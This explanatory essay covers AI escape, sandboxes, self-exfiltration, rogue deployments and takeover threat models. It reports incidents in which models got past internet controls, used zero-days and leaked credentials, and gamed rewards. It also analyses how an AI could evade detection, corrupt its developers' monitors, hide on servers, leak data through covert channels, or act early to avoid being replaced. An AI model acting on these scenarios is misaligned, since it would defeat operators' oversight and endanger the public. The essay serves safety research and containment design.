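# Capability thresholds for AI escape: when manipulating operators or exploiting security holes makes an AI dangerous

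## What do "AI escape" and "capability threshold" mean?

An AI escape happens when an AI system acts or runs outside the technical limits that its operators set. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a system could do a particular dangerous thing, such as defeat the people and software that confine it, or cause mass physical harm. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener already worried that people might lose control of intelligent machines, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The concern has since entered law and company policy. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite a California statute that counts loss of control among the incidents AI developers should report, and companies such as Google DeepMind that have committed to testing their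 models for abilities that could undermine human control.

### Agents and the people who run them

The system that might escape is usually an AI agent, a program that can act in the world with limited human oversight. The agent is built around a model, a neural network that takes in text or images and produces an output. The model's weights are numbers that set the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes, and training adjusts them. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough suitable computer chips can run the model, so much of the discussion of escape is about where the weights are.

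A model by itself only produces output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. An agent also needs scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, pursue goals and act. Typically, the model writes a request to use a tool, such as running a command or opening a web page. The scaffolding carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. This loop may repeat many times before a person reads any of it.

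Stix and colleagues distinguish an agent's affordances, the resources and openings that its surroundings offer, from its permissions, the actions it has authority to take. An office agent might run on a computer with a mail program (an affordance) but lack authority to send anything without a colleague's approval. The agent can ignore that rule if it exists only as a sentence in its instructions. But if the mail program blocks unapproved messages, the rule is a technical limit, and getting around it would be a small escape.

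Operators can normally stop an agent, inspect it and retrain it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has done each. Anthropic built an automatic classifier that monitors test runs for aggressive attempts to probe or leave the test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The company also searches transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, for misconduct that nobody caught at the time. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model had begun to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier saved version with altered tasks.

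When people can no longer do these things, writers call it loss of control, though they disagree about how severe the situation must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would cover a system that merely operates beyond its intended scope. If an agent slips out of a test environment on Monday and its operators shut it down on Tuesday, it has escaped, and the incident meets the senators' definition of loss of control but not the expert report's. Stix and colleagues would probably class it as a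 "deviation", the mildest of their three degrees, if it did little harm and was easy to contain.

### Four kinds of escape

People use the one word for events that differ a good deal in how hard they are to reverse.

| Kind of escape | What happens | Where the model runs afterwards | Can the operators switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a sandbox | The agent reaches files or machines beyond its restricted environment | On the same computers as before, or others nearby | Yes, by ending the run or shutting down the machines |
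| Gaining internet access that nobody granted | The agent exchanges data with outside systems | On the same computers as before | Yes, but this does not undo what it did outside |
| Copying the weights elsewhere | A copy of the model reaches hardware that the operators do not control | In two places | Only the original |
| Starting an unauthorised deployment inside the developer's own computers | The model runs there without the usual safeguards | In the developer's datacentre | Yes, at worst by shutting down the whole datacentre |

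Every "yes" in the last column depends on somebody noticing in time. In its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic expected its monitors to catch most egregious conduct, but many of them read an agent's records only after it has acted. The company conceded that such monitors are unsuitable for irreversible actions.

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that should stop a program from affecting anything outside it. Some sandboxes have outbound access, which lets a program inside send data to other systems. Leaving the sandbox and reaching the internet are therefore separate events. An agent might break out into an internal network with no internet connection, or it might reach the internet without bypassing any controls. In 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed controls that should have kept them offline, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident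 and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic's models, in another incident that year, used a connection that a third party's test environment had left open by mistake. In a third, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents open internet access, according to its *Incident Report*, so reaching the internet was not an escape, whatever the agents then did with it.

Copying a model's weights to outside machines, which researchers call self-exfiltration when the model does it, is the kind of escape that most clearly takes away the operators' ability to shut the model down. The original stays where it was, but the copy depends on whoever controls the new machines, and they may not know what they are running. According to Anthropic, the model would have to set up scaffolding on an outside server and then pay for or steal more computing power to stay in operation.

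A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The term comes from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, where it covers any copy of a model running without the developer's safety measures, including one started by a thief or a disloyal employee. According to the essay, theft of the weights may be fairly easy to prevent, because a datacentre can limit how much data leaves it, but a copy that gets out is hard to shut down. An unauthorised copy inside the datacentre may be much harder to prevent, because an agent doing AI research there may already have access to both weights and chips. However, the developers know where the datacentre is and can, at great expense, turn everything off.

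An internal deployment can be small. Anthropic considers both a complete copy of the model with its own chips and just a client program with privileged access to a model that is already running. Redwood Research imagines a deployment with ten chips for an hour, enough to take thousands of unmonitored steps in search of something more lasting. Anthropic thinks staff might notice missing chips because they are so valuable, but it rated this safeguard as weak.

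### Ways through a barrier

A barrier can fail through its software or through the people who look after it, and computer security has a settled vocabulary for both.

- A **vulnerability** is a flaw that lets someone break a system's rules. An online shop has one if any visitor can read other customers' invoices by changing a number in the web address.
- An **exploit** is the method or code that makes use of such a flaw. For the shop, it could be a short program that tries every invoice number and saves the results.
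- A **zero-day** is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it at the time someone uses it. A burglar who discovers that a common lock opens with a bent hairpin has the equivalent until the manufacturer finds out.
- A **credential** is whatever proves to a system that a user may come in, such as the password to an email account.
- **Social engineering** is getting a person to open the way. A caller who claims to be from the bank and asks for the code on your phone is practising it.

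OpenAI's agents used two of these in July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident: zero-days in a service that supplied software packages, and credentials that users of other companies' services had left exposed online.

Social engineering is a form of manipulation. Manipulation means changing what people believe or do by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses. When an AI is the manipulator, the person who matters most is the gatekeeper, someone who can release it or widen its access. If a gatekeeper releases an AI without being manipulated, for profit or out of conviction, the AI has not escaped.

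### Why ability alone does not predict an escape

Capability is what a system can do, propensity is what it tends to do, and opportunity is what its surroundings allow it to do. Researchers test for capability and propensity separately, and AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* contrasts tests of what models can do with tests of whether they will misbehave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* holds that a loss of control would require capability, propensity and opportunity. It breaks opportunity down into the criticality of the systems the AI interacts with, the channels it can use, and the actions it is authorized to take.

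A 2026 Anthropic experiment came close to varying propensity alone. Researchers further trained a large Claude model on 80 real training tasks that a model could win by cheating, then placed it in simulated security tests where another language model generated the response to every command. The retrained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. Anthropic reports that the model from before this extra training misbehaved far less in the same simulations. The extra training may also have added some skill, and models may behave differently on a real network. But a test of hacking ability would probably not have distinguished the two versions, and the difference that mattered was in what they tended to do to finish a task.

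Having the opportunity to escape doesn't mean a model will, either. Anthropic's alignment assessment of its own incidents describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to other people's systems. Three is a minimum, because the search missed a set of transcripts in which the company later found a fourth case, but it is a very small share of the runs.

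*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) borrows from criminology the idea that harm needs a motive, an ability and weak control. For AI, it measures weak control as the system's ability to evade monitoring, including by persuading or sabotaging monitors. The three factors are hard to separate in a capable system, because a system that gets better at persuasion or sabotage can weaken the controls on it.

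Developers still measure capability first because a system's propensities hardly matter if tests show that it lacks an ability the harm would require. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. Once a system passes the threshold, the argument no longer applies, and safety depends on good behaviour and effective barriers. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview better aligned with its developers' intentions than any earlier model, but still rated its risk as higher, though very low, because it was more capable.

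### Fixed and moving thresholds

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment theory, distinguishes absolute thresholds from relative ones. An absolute threshold stays the same whatever anyone else can do. One example is an AI knowing that it runs on a computer, that the computer has an off switch, and that the internet leads to more computers. A relative threshold moves as the abilities of others change. Arbital's example is the point at which an AI can do things, within some field, that people would not have thought of.

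The escape threshold is the level of ability at which an AI could defeat the particular people and systems that confine it. It therefore differs between laboratories, and a company can raise it by repairing its sandbox. It can also fall suddenly without any change to the model. If somebody leaves an internet connection open by mistake, an agent needs almost no ability to get online, so an escape by that route is poor evidence of exceptional skill.

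The destructive-capability threshold is the level at which an AI could itself cause, or enable someone to cause, mass physical harm. This threshold also moves. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, the AI-risk researcher Kaj Sotala notes that how skilled an AI must be at biological warfare to pose a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are.

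Two further terms describe how far ahead of everyone else an AI would have to be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" means having enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. Sotala thought this was too high a bar for deciding when to worry, so he added "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. By catastrophic he means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. He argues that an AI with rivals might act at that lower level if waiting would let another system act first.

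Many writers on AI risk claim that an AI becomes decisively dangerous once it can manipulate people or take over computer systems weaker than itself. They say this point comes well before the AI could destroy anything physical on its own.

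## Why might control over people and computers matter before destructive power?

The claim rests on an argument with four premises:

1. An AI can do whatever it can get people and machines to do for it.
2. People and machines already hold money, laboratories, weapons and computing power.
3. To get the use of these, the AI need only outmatch the weakest people and systems it can reach.
4. Once the AI has slipped out of its operators' control, they may be unable to correct it.

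If all four are true, an AI that can deceive the right employee or break into the right server doesn't need to build a weapon, because many already exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Kaj Sotala, Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky did the most to develop this argument. None of them presents it in exactly these four steps, and they disagree about how capable the AI would have to be and where the trouble would start.

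The argument does not address an AI's motives. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the reasoning in Bostrom's book, lists the AI's power to take control of the world's resources as one premise. It lists separately the claims that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal and that most such goals would give it a reason to gather resources. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, also separates power from motive in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" AIs want to overthrow humanity, and then considers only whether they could, so readers can accept this part of his argument even if they think hostile AI is very unlikely.

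### Acting through others

An AI can act through other people, as every general and company director does. Sotala points out that whoever is authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start World War III with no more than human intelligence. The destructive power lies in the missiles and the people who obey the order to launch them, so an AI that could deceive or coerce the person giving the order could use both.

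How much power an AI could borrow in this way depends on what people will do when someone asks, pays or lies to them. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that an AI could steal money and use it to hire people, including criminals who would not know whom they were working for. He pointed out that North Korea raises revenue by stealing money around the world, though its hacking abilities are far weaker than those of the United States or China. Patel objected that the financial system is full of delays and of steps that need a physical person, such as opening a bank account. Shulman conceded that nobody builds a nation's army by stealing tens of billions of dollars, and claimed only that the money would make a range of quiet, illicit actions possible.

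For anything larger, Shulman suggests that an AI could form alliances. Small bands of Spaniards overthrew the Aztec empire with forces made up overwhelmingly of local people who resented it, and later subjugated those allies too. An AI might likewise offer technology to countries that lag behind the leaders, in return for land, workers and server farms. Patel doubts that any government would be stupid enough to accept, though he concedes that the AI might pose as a human group. Shulman answers that a government might accept because it expects a rival to accept if it refuses.

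The Spanish example supports the idea that a small party can win through allies. It gives weaker support to the idea that influence comes before force, because the Spaniards arrived with better weapons and could win local battles from the start. Shulman also does not think persuasion alone would be enough, and counts it as one tool among several. When Patel suggested that a superhuman chatbot might destroy a country's morale with propaganda, Shulman replied that none of this is "a magic weapon", since people resist persuasion a good deal.

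People and machines control the means of mass harm, but few of them could give an AI access to those means on their own. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger observed that few computer control systems could harm people directly at the time, but they expected automation and internet-connected devices to add many more. In Shulman's extreme case, a country keeps up with its rivals by automating its factories and army with AIs that have secretly escaped control, and the takeover happens when the army disobeys an order.

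Biological weapons complicate the expected order. According to Shulman, they depend less on heavy equipment and more on scientific skill than any other weapon of mass destruction. So an AI that was very good at biology but poor at deception might cross the destructive-capability threshold while a careful operator could still see through its lies. It would need someone to do the laboratory work, but a malicious customer could do that without being manipulated.

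### How able would the AI have to be?

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on advanced agents lists properties that each bring their own dangers. An AI that merely knows it has an off switch does nothing about it. If it also plans backwards from its goals to the actions that would serve them, it can work out that a shutdown would interfere with those goals. Yudkowsky thinks developers need to start worrying about shutdown once an AI has both abilities.

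An AI that can also model human psychology could guess what behaviour its programmers want and display it. It could hide facts about itself and manipulate its operators or people outside. Yudkowsky then adds what he calls pivotal material capabilities, such as factories that quickly copy themselves, a strong mastery of biology, or molecular nanotechnology (building machines from individual atoms and molecules). An AI with one of these might be decisive even if it were poor at everything else. Manipulation has no special priority on the list, because an AI might become dangerous through engineering first.

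The boldest claim in the entry is that great skill can make up for a great material disadvantage. A superhuman Go program might beat the best human player even after giving away two stones, and Yudkowsky suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might talk its way out of confinement or "eat the stock market in a month starting from $1000". But Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see, and a program can practise it millions of times. Traders can't see the whole market, and people can change its rules during trading. In *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 online discussion of a chapter of Bostrom's book, one participant replied to a similar scenario that the world would close its stock markets before it let a single trader dominate them.

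Yudkowsky answers such objections with what he calls cognitive uncontainability. He argues that when people only partly know the rules of a field, they cannot list everything a cleverer agent might try, so they cannot safely assume a limit on what it might achieve. He counts human psychology as such a field. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), he had already called the mistaken belief that we understand AI the greatest danger it poses. This is a fair warning against confidence, but not knowing the AI's options is no evidence that one of them would work, and the same reply could be made to any objection.

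Shulman told Patel that if a takeover is likely, it shouldn't be very hard to sketch rough outlines of how it could go. Patel gave Yudkowsky's opposing view, that a strong chess program will beat you even though you can't predict its moves. Shulman replied that a spectator can still say something about chess, for instance that great players build up a better position and later convert it into captures. People who know how hacking and power politics work can judge an AI's chances in the same rough way.

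Bostrom sets the bar highest. Chapter 6 of his *Superintelligence*, as *Superintelligence 8* summarises it, names six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world:

- **Intelligence amplification**, to make itself more intelligent.
- **Strategising**, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- **Social manipulation**, to escape human control and win support.
- **Hacking**, to escape, and to steal hardware, money and infrastructure.
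- **Technology research**, to create military force or surveillance.
- **Economic productivity**, to earn the money that the rest would cost.

Two of Bostrom's six superpowers, manipulation and hacking, are ways of getting out, and most of the six are ways of getting hold of what other people have. But an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that could fool one tired engineer would fall far short. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI first improves itself until it has all six, then prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and escapes at that stage if it still needs to, which makes escape a minor step. His list shows why manipulation and hacking would be useful, but it doesn't support the idea that the danger starts when an AI can barely outwit its keepers.

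Participants in the discussion also noticed that one superpower could substitute for another. An AI with exceptional social skill could get human researchers to improve it, and an AI with money could hire them. If that is right, an AI might need only one great strength and ordinary ability in other areas.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the discussion quotes, doubted that intelligence brings power so reliably. Bostrom had argued that a small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Perhaps, he wrote, a supercomputer will be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. A participant answered that mice living among elephants may still have to worry about humans. Davis's objection is a good reason not to infer world domination from general intelligence, but it does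 not apply to an argument that starts from particular skills that can be measured directly, such as breaking into servers.

Sotala argues that writers care about superintelligence because it is assumed to include the abilities needed to take over the world, so an AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying. He calls them crucial capabilities and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, though he adds that others no doubt exist. This also answers the common objection that no AI will excel at every dimension of intelligence, since an AI would only have to excel at the ones needed for a takeover. According to the abstract of his longer treatment, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, such abilities could emerge anywhere between near-term "narrow AI" and full superintelligence.

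Others also expect abilities to arrive unevenly. Turchin and Denkenberger imagined a computer virus that could not improve itself but was superhuman at finding software flaws or writing fraudulent emails, and so spread to a huge amount of hardware. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he expects superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. But a single superhuman ability may not be enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI would need a range of advanced capabilities, including deception and persuasion, which together might let it disable oversight and hide what it had done.

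### Numbers in place of brilliance

Karnofsky thinks an AI could be dangerous without being better than people at anything. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer, and calculates how many copies its developer could run.

Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky takes the figures for his calculation from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and supposes that such a system arrives around 2036. Training it takes 10<sup>30</sup> calculations, and running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second. The computing used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or roughly 300 million years. This means the computers that trained the model could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and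 between five and ten per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

The result depends almost entirely on the ratio between the two inputs. If each copy took a hundred times as much computing, there would be three million of them. Karnofsky's central comparison is with highly skilled people on another planet, fast growing in number and already rivalling the world's population, who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He writes that we ought to worry about them, and so about a large set of AIs without bodies. Three million copies would fall far short of the world's population, so the comparison would then hold only if they could multiply. Copies of one model also differ from a human population in that they share their weaknesses, so a method that catches one may catch them all.

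Karnofsky expects that a large population of AIs would find some way to be safe from shutdown, for example by recruiting people to rent servers in their own names, though he admits that humans unplugging servers would make things harder for them. He also considers a more cautious world, in which people run human-level AI on only a tiny share of the available computers. He describes this world, in a phrase borrowed from Shulman, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI that broke into enough servers to run a few copies of itself could start to earn money, find allies and multiply. He concludes that people in this world should worry about any AI that can find enough security holes to get free, which means the danger starts at the escape threshold.

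### One weak target among many

Karnofsky has the impression that computer systems are full of security holes, and that finding them takes only ordinary competence. If so, an AI that can approach many people or servers may not need much skill. If it has 300 targets, each with an independent 1% chance of yielding, the chance that at least one yields is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%.

But failed attempts leave traces. Suppose now that the AI tries its targets one by one, that defenders notice each failure with probability 10%, and that they end the run when they do. On any given try, three things can happen:

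- The target yields, with probability 0.01.
- The target holds and defenders notice, with probability 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099.
- The target holds and nobody notices, with probability 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, and the AI tries the next one.

The chance that the AI ever succeeds is 0.01/(1 − 0.891), or about 9%. The AI keeps trying until it either succeeds or is detected, and detection is about ten times as likely to come first. Giving it a million targets would not help, because it would almost never get to most of them. If defenders notice only 1% of failures, success and detection are about equally likely to come first. If they notice only 0.1%, the chance of success rises to about 91% with an unlimited supply of targets, or 88% with 300. So in this model, the number of weak targets matters much less than how often an attempt succeeds compared with how often somebody notices it fail.

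However, defenders have to do more than stop the run in which they detect an attempt. If they stop one run at the 10% detection rate and then let nine more go ahead unchanged, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is about 62%. A developer that runs many copies of a model and treats each attempt as an isolated fault would be in this position.

The 95% figure assumes that the 300 targets are independent. If they are all servers running the same program, and the AI has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in it, then the chance of getting into at least one server is only 1%, though the same flaw could let the AI into all of them. With ten different programs, each used by 30 servers, the chance is about 10%. Colleagues are not independent targets either, since they have had the same training and warn each other about suspicious messages.

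Uncertainty about the AI has the same effect. An estimated 1% chance per target could reflect a 50% chance that the AI has no usable ability and a 50% chance that it succeeds 2% of the time. The chance of at least one success among 300 targets would then be about 50%, rather than 95%. Conversely, an AI that learns from its failures would do better with each attempt, so the simple calculation would understate the risk.

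The weakest target may also be of little use to an AI. Breaking into a forgotten office printer may bring it no closer to a laboratory or to its own weights. The AI must get through every barrier on a path to something it can use, though the weakest such path is enough. If that path has three barriers, a 95% chance of passing each one gives about an 86% chance overall, while a 9% chance at each gives less than one in a thousand. Defenders can lengthen the path, which is one reason a high chance of some breach somewhere is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

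### When the controls themselves fail

Shulman told Patel that before AIs could shoot anyone or seize territory, they would have to do many things that their developers would notice and train out of them. So the developers' controls must already have failed by the time of any open violence. Those controls are software running on computers. They include the program that adjusts the model's weights in response to feedback, the tools for examining what goes on inside the model, and the monitors that limit what it does on the internet. An AI could alter all of these if it could take over the servers it runs on, or slip flaws into the next generation's software while helping to write it.

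From that point the developers would see a "Potemkin village", a false front that makes everything appear to be going well. They would keep supplying computers, electricity and robots to a system they believed they had made safe. When Patel asked what would happen once the AI had broken out of its isolation, Shulman said that these systems are already connected to the internet, and that his story did not require the weights to leave their servers. There are few giant server farms, and people know where they are, so an AI that had escaped its developers' control might do best to stay on one and remain hidden.

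Turchin and Denkenberger give further reasons why an AI might prefer to stay with its owners. If it ran away, people would search for it and might shut down the internet or the electricity supply to stop it. Its former owners would probably still have the original AI, and could make copies to hunt the escaped one. An AI that cooperated with its owners would save the effort of hiding and fighting, so Turchin and Denkenberger expect that it would gain power faster and could wait until very late to turn on them.

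A visible escape may weaken the AI's position, so getting out may not be the decisive moment. Whether the operators could still correct the AI depends on what it has taken over. Shulman notes that people could destroy the servers, at least until the AI had its own infrastructure or some hold over human society. That hold could be the threat of mass murder. Governments might hesitate to bomb a server farm if the AI there had shown that it could kill most of their citizens with a disease. His scenario therefore still needs destructive power, but at a later stage, to protect an advantage that the AI first gained by hacking.

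According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, those who expect extinction generally believe that activating a superintelligent AI before anyone knows how to align it would cause an irreversible loss of control. They also believe that technology broadly favours attack over defence. Both beliefs are about superintelligence, and they don't necessarily apply to an AI that has only just got past a tired gatekeeper or an unpatched server.

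The five writers' main differences are these:

| Writer | Ability the AI would need | Where it would start |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, in Arbital | Any of several, including strongly superhuman persuasion or engineering | Possibly from close confinement with few resources |
| Bostrom, in *Superintelligence 8* | Superpowers that exceed the rest of civilisation combined | In secret, after it has improved itself |
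| Sotala | Only the abilities that do the damage, at a level that depends on the world's defences | Anywhere, including in a post its owners gave it |
| Shulman, interviewed by Patel | Enough hacking skill to take over its own servers | In the developer's datacentre |
| Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | Human-level skill in very large numbers | On company servers, or on rented or hacked ones |

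### Acting early, with poor odds

Bostrom describes an AI that waits until it can win. Sotala asks what happens if it has rivals. Suppose two AIs could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore has reason to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is low.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 10% chance of success if it acts today and an 80% chance if it prepares for a year. Waiting is the better choice unless the AI thinks it more than 87.5% likely that it will be replaced or overtaken within the year, since 80% of the remaining 12.5% is 10%. But if a year's preparation would raise its chance only to 20%, a replacement risk of just over 50% would make acting now the better choice. So the AIs that gain little by waiting have the most reason to hurry. A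 model whose training has finished may be one of them, because its abilities are more or less fixed while its developer is already building something stronger.

Shulman expects some AIs to reason this way. Some would rather act early than let a later generation replace them, and others might fear discovery if they delayed. Turchin and Denkenberger guessed that about 100 teams would reach human-level AI within two years of one another. Assuming the teams were evenly spaced, they estimated a gap of roughly seven days between one and the next. The estimate is very rough, but it leads them to the useful idea of a "young AI", which has abilities only slightly above the human level and very little time. Such an AI could not search for an elegant plan and would probably choose a cruder, more brutal one.

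An AI in a hurry to act would become dangerous to the public at a lower level of ability. Even with almost no chance of ruling the world, it might kill a great many people in a failed attempt. Sotala describes a scenario in which several not very capable AIs each break with their makers because they expect a more capable one to come along, and do catastrophic damage before anyone contains them. He adds that such an AI may not want to rule anything, only to reach a position where more powerful AIs cannot overcome it.

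All this assumes that the AI minds being replaced. Shulman suspects that it may care little about the survival of any particular copy of itself, since training constantly creates and discards copies. If it also expected its successor to share its goals, it would have no reason to hurry. Sotala's calculation also leaves out whatever the AI's owners would let it do if it behaved well, which it would lose if a revolt failed. So the timing depends on the AI's goals and expectations, which a test of its abilities would not reveal.

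### What follows by logic, and what needs evidence

If an AI could do mass harm either by making a weapon or by getting hold of somebody else's, the danger begins as soon as it can do either. A developer who tests only whether a model could design a weapon may therefore miss the start of the danger. The claim that an AI will be able to get a weapon through manipulation or hacking before it can make one is a forecast, not a logical consequence, and it looks least secure in biology, where so much depends on knowledge.

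If an AI makes enough independent attempts to manipulate people or break into servers, and none are detected, at least one will almost certainly succeed. But estimating the chance of success in practice requires evidence about how often real people and servers yield, how often anyone notices, and how likely one defence is to fail when another does. Assumptions that all sound reasonable can put the estimate anywhere from 9% to 95%.

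The last two premises are also in tension, which none of these writers fully resolves. Weaker defences can be beaten by a less capable AI, but its operators are then more likely to be able to find it and shut it down. For the danger to start early, the same AI must be modest enough to arrive soon and capable enough to avoid correction. Shulman's answer is that the AI corrupts the controls before anyone knows there is something to correct, and Karnofsky's is that large numbers of AIs make up for modest skill. Both answers are coherent, but either would fail if operators noticed the first breach in time and could still trust the tools they used to respond to it.

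## What can a sandbox prevent, and what does internet access change?

A sandbox limits what an AI can reach before anyone notices a breach. Most sandboxes have several nested barriers, each stopping something different.

### The layers, from the inside out

The innermost barrier is a process sandbox, which restricts what a process, or running program, can do. A process can calculate freely in its own memory, but it has to go through the operating system to open a file or contact another machine. The sandbox blocks some of these requests. Suppose an agent fixing a fault in a company's software mistakenly issues a command that would delete every file it can reach. If the sandbox allows changes only inside the project folder, the command will delete the project but nothing else on the disk.

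A container gives a group of processes their own view of the machine, so they cannot see files outside the container. But all the containers on a machine share the core of one operating system, and a flaw in that core, or in the software that sets the containers up, can expose the whole machine. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes one such flaw in runc, a program that many agent sandboxes rely on. A leftover reference to a folder on the host machine let a malicious container reach the host's files until the developers fixed the flaw.

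A virtual machine imitates an entire computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor divides the real hardware among several virtual machines. An agent that takes over the operating system inside one controls only that virtual machine. But it shares a processor with the hypervisor, and programs that share a processor can sometimes be used to extract information about each other from the traces they leave in the processor's temporary memory.

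*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor that would end this sharing, for use with AIs that might threaten humanity. The AI would run on processor cores with no wiring to the hypervisor's memory. To use a disk or a network, it would leave a request in a small shared area of memory, and the hypervisor would decide whether to carry it out.

Guillotine would enclose the model itself, whereas the sandboxes around most of today's agents enclose only the commands the model issues. The model runs elsewhere, on its developer's servers. An agent that breaks out of such a sandbox reaches the machine where its commands run, which may hold customers' data but usually not the model's weights.

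The next barrier is the network, where a firewall or gateway can refuse all connections or allow only those to approved addresses. It can also cap how much data leaves. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the gateway lets out one gigabyte a day, copying the weights out would take about 1,000 days. A stolen password is a few dozen bytes, so it would get out almost at once.

Operators can also unplug the machines from every outside network, which engineers call an air gap. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) points out that an air gap protects nothing on the AI's side. A disconnected AI could still tamper with the tests that operators use to judge it or the software that monitors it, or leave changes in the hardware that survive a reset. Guillotine would include switches that physically disconnect the datacentre's network cables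 and, as a last resort, a way to flood the building.

The outermost layer is the staff, who read the outputs, set the permissions and install the hardware. Mickens and colleagues trust them only partly, so their design requires several administrators to vote on important decisions. Inspectors also check that nobody has added hardware, because an AI might talk a technician into attaching some.

None of these layers is dependable alone. Babcock and colleagues checked the security records of the major sandboxing and virtual-machine products and found that every product they checked had had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. They recommend combining dissimilar mechanisms so that a single flaw does not compromise them all. This does not protect against what operators deliberately let through every layer, such as the AI's answers.

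### Every answer is a channel

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied Oracle AI, which does nothing in the world except answer questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. An oracle's answers can do no harm if nobody acts on them, but then they are also useless. If a hospital asks an oracle to design a drug and then gives the drug to patients, the oracle has affected those patients. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds that people might become dependent on an oracle, though it still rates oracles as strictly safer than unrestricted AIs.

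One response is to limit the answers the AI can give. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, took up the philosopher David Chalmers's problem of how to study a superintelligent AI without anything leaking out of its confinement. His protocol ranks types of communication by how much information crosses the barrier, and at the strict end the AI may only answer yes or no.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so 20 answers can pick out one of 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) possibilities. An operator who uses 20 questions to narrow down a design has let the AI choose among about a million designs. But the operator's questions allowed for all of those designs, and the AI has had no chance to slip in an argument or a piece of code.

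The AI might also communicate through a covert channel, a route that nobody intended for communication. Yampolskiy started from a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed in 1973: how to run a program on confidential data without the program leaking it. In Lampson's example, a customer gives private data to a service, which sends a bill to the customer and a copy to the service's owner. The service could hide some of the data in the exact amount, for instance by charging $10.37 instead of $10.38. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code with its processor's cooling fan. He thinks long-term confinement is unlikely to work, and offers his protocol as a way to give researchers a little more time.

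Lampson advised making a covert channel as narrow as possible if it can't be removed. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that this may not limit the harm. An ordinary program that leaks one bit of a customer's record will probably leak a useless one. An AI that understands the record can choose the most damaging bit, such as whether the customer has a particular diagnosis. The recipient has to know which question the bit answers, but two capable agents may settle on the same obvious question without discussing it.

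Narrow channels still protect data that is harmful only if a large amount leaks, such as a model's weights. They help little when a short message is enough to do harm, and the most important message may be very short. If operators ask the model whether it is safe to release, it can influence them with a one-bit answer and doesn't need a secret code.

Tight restrictions also tend not to last. Babcock and colleagues worry that a researcher who reaches the limits of what a container allows will break something essential to its security to get on with the work.

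### What the computability theorem proves

Could operators avoid the problem by checking an AI before they run it? Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every situation, whether running the program would harm people. The proof is short:

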